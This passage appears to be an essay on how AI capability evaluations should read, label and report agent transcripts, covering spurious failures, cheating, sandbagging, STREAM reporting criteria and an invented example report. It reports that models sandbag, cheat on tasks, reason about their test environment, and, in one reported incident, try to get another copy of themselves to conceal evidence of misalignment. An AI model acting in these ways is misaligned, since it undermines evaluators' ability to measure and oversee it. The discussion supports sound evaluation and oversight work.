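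Goemans and colleagues tell evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. This rule depends on readers spotting those failures, and a reader who doesn't recognise soft refusals will stop too early. The evaluators also make these improvements on a development set, a group of tasks set aside for the purpose. New kinds of spurious failure can therefore appear in the final test, so someone has to read those transcripts too.

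The amount of elicitation should match the attacker's resources. A weak attacker won't build elaborate tools, but a government might, and it might also train the model on secret records of security flaws. Evaluators can't reproduce that training, and transcripts won't show what it would have added. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold conservatively.

Their treatment of sandbagging is the most outdated part. In 2024 they called it hypothetical and thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By June 2026, METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This doesn't prove that Sol sandbagged, but it makes sandbagging hard to dismiss as hypothetical.

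The safety case's main evidence against sandbagging comes from fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further on examples of successful solutions. This training should make it hard for a model to keep holding back. The method doesn't rely on readers, which is an advantage because sandbagging is what they are worst at detecting. But it can fail if the examples are poor or the model doesn't learn a general skill from them.

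A clean set of transcripts is weak evidence on this point. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caveat about its alignment tests, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as simply true or false, and they suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of the four claims in the table. If the claims fail independently, the chance that all four hold is

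0.9^4 ≈ 66%

The chance that all the claims hold could be as high as 90% if they all fail in the same circumstances, or as low as 60% if no two ever fail together. If any claim fails, the low score no longer shows that the model is safe, though it may still be safe.

### What recent documents claim and report

Developers can no longer make an inability argument about hacking for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places Astra at the company's "Critical" level, and Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet at cyber tasks.

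Narrower claims of this kind remain common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity but says that none reaches that level in AI self-improvement. Readers would have to check the same four points to support the claim about self-improvement.

Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. This comparison could mislead if one model refuses more often, so someone needs to read transcripts from both. Anthropic left a margin for error by giving Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which it considers more capable than Sonnet 5.

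OpenAI's plans rely more on control. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use and protection against misuse after release. Such measures can show that a capable model is unlikely to do harm, but not that it lacks the capability. Transcripts still matter for this approach because the September guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents.

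To judge a transcript review, an outsider needs to know how many transcripts the evaluators examined, how they chose them, who read them and how much the readers disagreed. Published reviews differ widely in how much of this they include.

| Review | Number | Selection | Readers | Disagreement or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI case study | Some of 6,390 | Failed attempts at ten tasks for hand reading | Researchers, with GPT-4.1 for targeted scans | Accuracy of the scans not measured |
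| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (cheating) | 385 | Attempts from HCAST and RE-Bench | GPT-5, then people for the 27 flagged | People rejected 13 of the 27 flags |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI on cheating | 475 per model | Hacking tasks that limit what the agent may do | A language model monitor | Error rates not published |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 | Mostly agents that used the main message board | GPT-5.6 Sol, with people checking selected passages | Examples of the AI readers' errors |

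The Sol review gives the least detail of the five, even though its result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR published the time horizon under all three scoring rules, so an outsider can see how much the result depends on the labels, but not how reliable the labels are. METR lists the access OpenAI provided, which included the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also have given the number of transcripts and described the readers in two more sentences.

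### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for dangerous capability tests. It has 28 criteria, and a model report can earn full, partial or no credit on each. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

Several criteria for reporting how a model's answers were graded would also suit transcript readers well. When people do the grading, the report should give their number and qualifications, describe their instructions, and explain whether they knew whose answers they were grading and how they settled disagreements. A report gets partial credit for stating that agreement was high, and full credit for giving a statistic such as kappa or explaining why none is suitable. When a model does the grading, the report should name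 the model, give an example prompt and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model.

Other criteria concern the conclusion. A report should explain which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators decided this before the test. If refusals affected the results, the report should disclose how much. It should also describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

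But these criteria are about grading answers, and a capture-the-flag task doesn't need a human or AI grader. None of the 28 criteria covers whether anyone read the transcripts to check that the passes and failures were valid. McCaslin and colleagues do mention such checks in their sample text on elicitation, where an imaginary evaluator reviews transcripts for spurious failures and for faults in the environment and scoring. The simplest extension would be to apply the criteria for graders to anyone, human or AI, who decides whether an attempt counts.

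STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed.

### An example entry for a model report

The following entry is invented. The threshold comes from an imaginary experiment in which cybersecurity apprentices attempted the same tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Ten attempts at each of ten private capture-the-flag tasks |
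| Claim | The model does worse than apprentices, who succeed in 20% of attempts (threshold set before the test) |
| Transcripts read | All 100 |
| Readers | Two security specialists who worked separately and did not know the model's name, and a third for disagreements |
| Passes | 12: seven valid, three by confirmed cheating, two disputed |
| Failures | 88: 68 genuine, ten refusals, ten caused by a missing program |
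| Disagreement before discussion | Four of the 88 failures (kappa 0.87 for genuine or spurious) and two of the 12 passes |
| Independent check | An outside body has access to every transcript and the original labels |

The third reader settled the four disagreements about failures, but the two passes remained in dispute because the task's rules didn't make clear whether the agent's shortcut was allowed. The evaluator should publish several success rates, because no single one suits every purpose.

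| Treatment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count every pass | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Count confirmed cheating as failure | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Count disputed passes as failures too | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Count confirmed cheating as failure and leave out spurious failures | 9 of 80 (11.3%) |
| Count every pass and leave out spurious failures | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Count every pass and every spurious failure as a success | 32 of 100 (32%) |

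The 7% figure includes only undisputed successes, so it is the right one for showing that the model has at least some ability. But it is the least cautious figure in the table for a claim of inability, because it counts every doubtful attempt as a failure.

The 11.3% figure leaves out the spurious failures but still depends on the assumption that the model couldn't have solved the three cheated tasks honestly. An evaluator making a cautious inability claim should therefore check it against the 15% figure, which also counts those passes as successes. The 15% figure depends on the assumption that the 20 spoiled attempts would have gone about as well as the rest. The 32% figure depends on neither assumption. It is almost certainly too high, but the evaluator can't rule it out without more tests.

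Five of the six figures are below the 20% threshold, but the claim is still uncertain. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 80 would run from about 8% to 25%. Ten attempts at the same task are not independent evidence about hacking in general, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The evaluator should install the missing program, find a way past the refusals and repeat the 20 spoiled attempts. If more than seven of them succeeded, the total would reach the threshold. Even if none did, the interval for 12 successes in 100 would run from about 6% to 20%, so the evaluator would need more tasks to claim inability with a comfortable margin. For now, the evaluator can accurately say that the model probably does worse than apprentices on these tasks, but that the test does not rule out apprentice-level performance.

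The entry should also give results by task. The main statistic UK AISI reports from its pre-release tests is the share of tasks solved at least once. Suppose the 12 passes came from five tasks, with all the cheated passes on one and both disputed passes on another. The model then solved five of the ten tasks, or four if the cheated passes are excluded, and three if the disputed passes are excluded too. If the missing program spoiled all ten attempts at a single task, that task was never tested.

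### Quoting from transcripts

An excerpt can show what a label means far better than a definition, but it can also mislead readers about what is typical. The most memorable passage in UK AISI's case study is probably A1's message beginning "My dearest friend". The finding with the greatest effect on a score was B4's apology, which is dull and appeared tens of thousands of times. Someone choosing excerpts for interest would have quoted A1 and might have left out B4.

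The same problem would arise if the evaluator quoted only one excerpt for the invented entry. An ingenious piece of cheating might lead people to think the model mostly cheated, although seven of its 12 passes were valid, and a clumsy failure might lead them to think it was harmless.

McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to include at least one sample question and answer from each test and to state whether it is representative. In their sample text, a hypothetical evaluator reports that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. An evaluator who quotes a transcript could likewise report how many other transcripts received the same label and whether the excerpt was chosen at random or because it was striking. Drawing one excerpt at random from each category in the entry would give a fairer picture than picking the best five.

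An excerpt also needs enough context for an outsider to check the label. If an excerpt from the depot task quotes the agent's plan to request the administrator's note, it should also include the request and the service's reply.

### Full transcripts and who can read them

Outsiders can't tell from excerpts what the evaluator left out. Publishing every transcript would solve that problem, but some contain working attacks on software that people still use, and others include a developer's confidential information. Publishing a transcript can also ruin a private test by giving away the solution.

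McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body in the model report. They also allow redaction as long as the example still shows how complex the task was. Their sample answer conceals a biological protocol but shows how many steps and roughly how many words are missing. A hacking transcript could similarly omit the commands but keep the order of events, the number of attempts and the scorer's decision. The independent body's statement is much more useful if it specifies which transcripts the body read and whether the body chose them.

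Outside reviewers got wider access in 2026. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR after incidents in which a misconfigured cyber test connected Claude to the open internet, although the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. Wider access matters because a developer that supplies only the transcripts it considers relevant may leave out important ones, as OpenAI did in its first selection for the Hugging Face investigation.

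The agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks. At an hour per transcript and 40 hours a week, one person could read 320 transcripts in that time. Reviewers with access to many thousands will therefore have to sample or use AI readers, and should report how they did so.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Assessors who work on site can examine sensitive records that a company would not send out or publish, but they still depend on the company for access.

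Reviewers have the most freedom when they can run a model themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator who runs such a model has all the transcripts and doesn't need the developer's permission to publish them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and tokens.

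### Whether anyone can audit expert judgment

Some people would object that this documentation makes the judgments look more rigorous than they are. A specialist who calls a failure genuine relies on experience that nobody else can inspect, and another specialist may disagree without either being able to prove who is right. A developer could also hire readers who tend to reach the conclusions it wants. The problem extends well beyond transcripts, because Goemans and colleagues also rely on experts to justify the choice of risk models, tasks, thresholds and test set-ups.

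An auditor can check what the experts saw, the rules they followed and where they disagreed. For the invented entry, an auditor could relabel the 12 passes and 20 spurious failures without seeing the original labels, which would take about 32 hours. The auditor could then relabel a random sample of the 68 genuine failures in the same way. If the auditor rejected two of the seven valid passes, the lowest success rate would fall from 7% to 5%. If the auditor found refusals among the genuine failures, the inability claim would weaken. Either way, readers could see from the published figures how much the disagreement mattered.

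McCaslin and colleagues tried something similar with STREAM. Five people used a draft of it to score two model reports, and the researchers clarified the criteria in response to their feedback.

The reply is strongest when a judgment leads to a prediction. A reader who blames a failure on a missing program implies that the agent may succeed once someone installs it, and a reader who thinks an agent was hopelessly stuck implies that a larger budget won't help. Anyone with access to the model and the task can test both predictions, whatever the reader's reasons were.

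It is weaker when no such test is available. Transcripts can't show whether ten capture-the-flag tasks are a good stand-in for an attack on a power grid, and researchers can't experiment on real power grids. An auditor can then check only who gave the opinion, what evidence they had and whether other experts disagreed. The objection is largely right about such judgments, and a safety case that depends on them deserves less confidence.

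Evaluators can at least set the rules before reading any transcripts. If they decide in advance that disputed passes will count as successes in an inability claim, they can't drop those passes later to get below the threshold.
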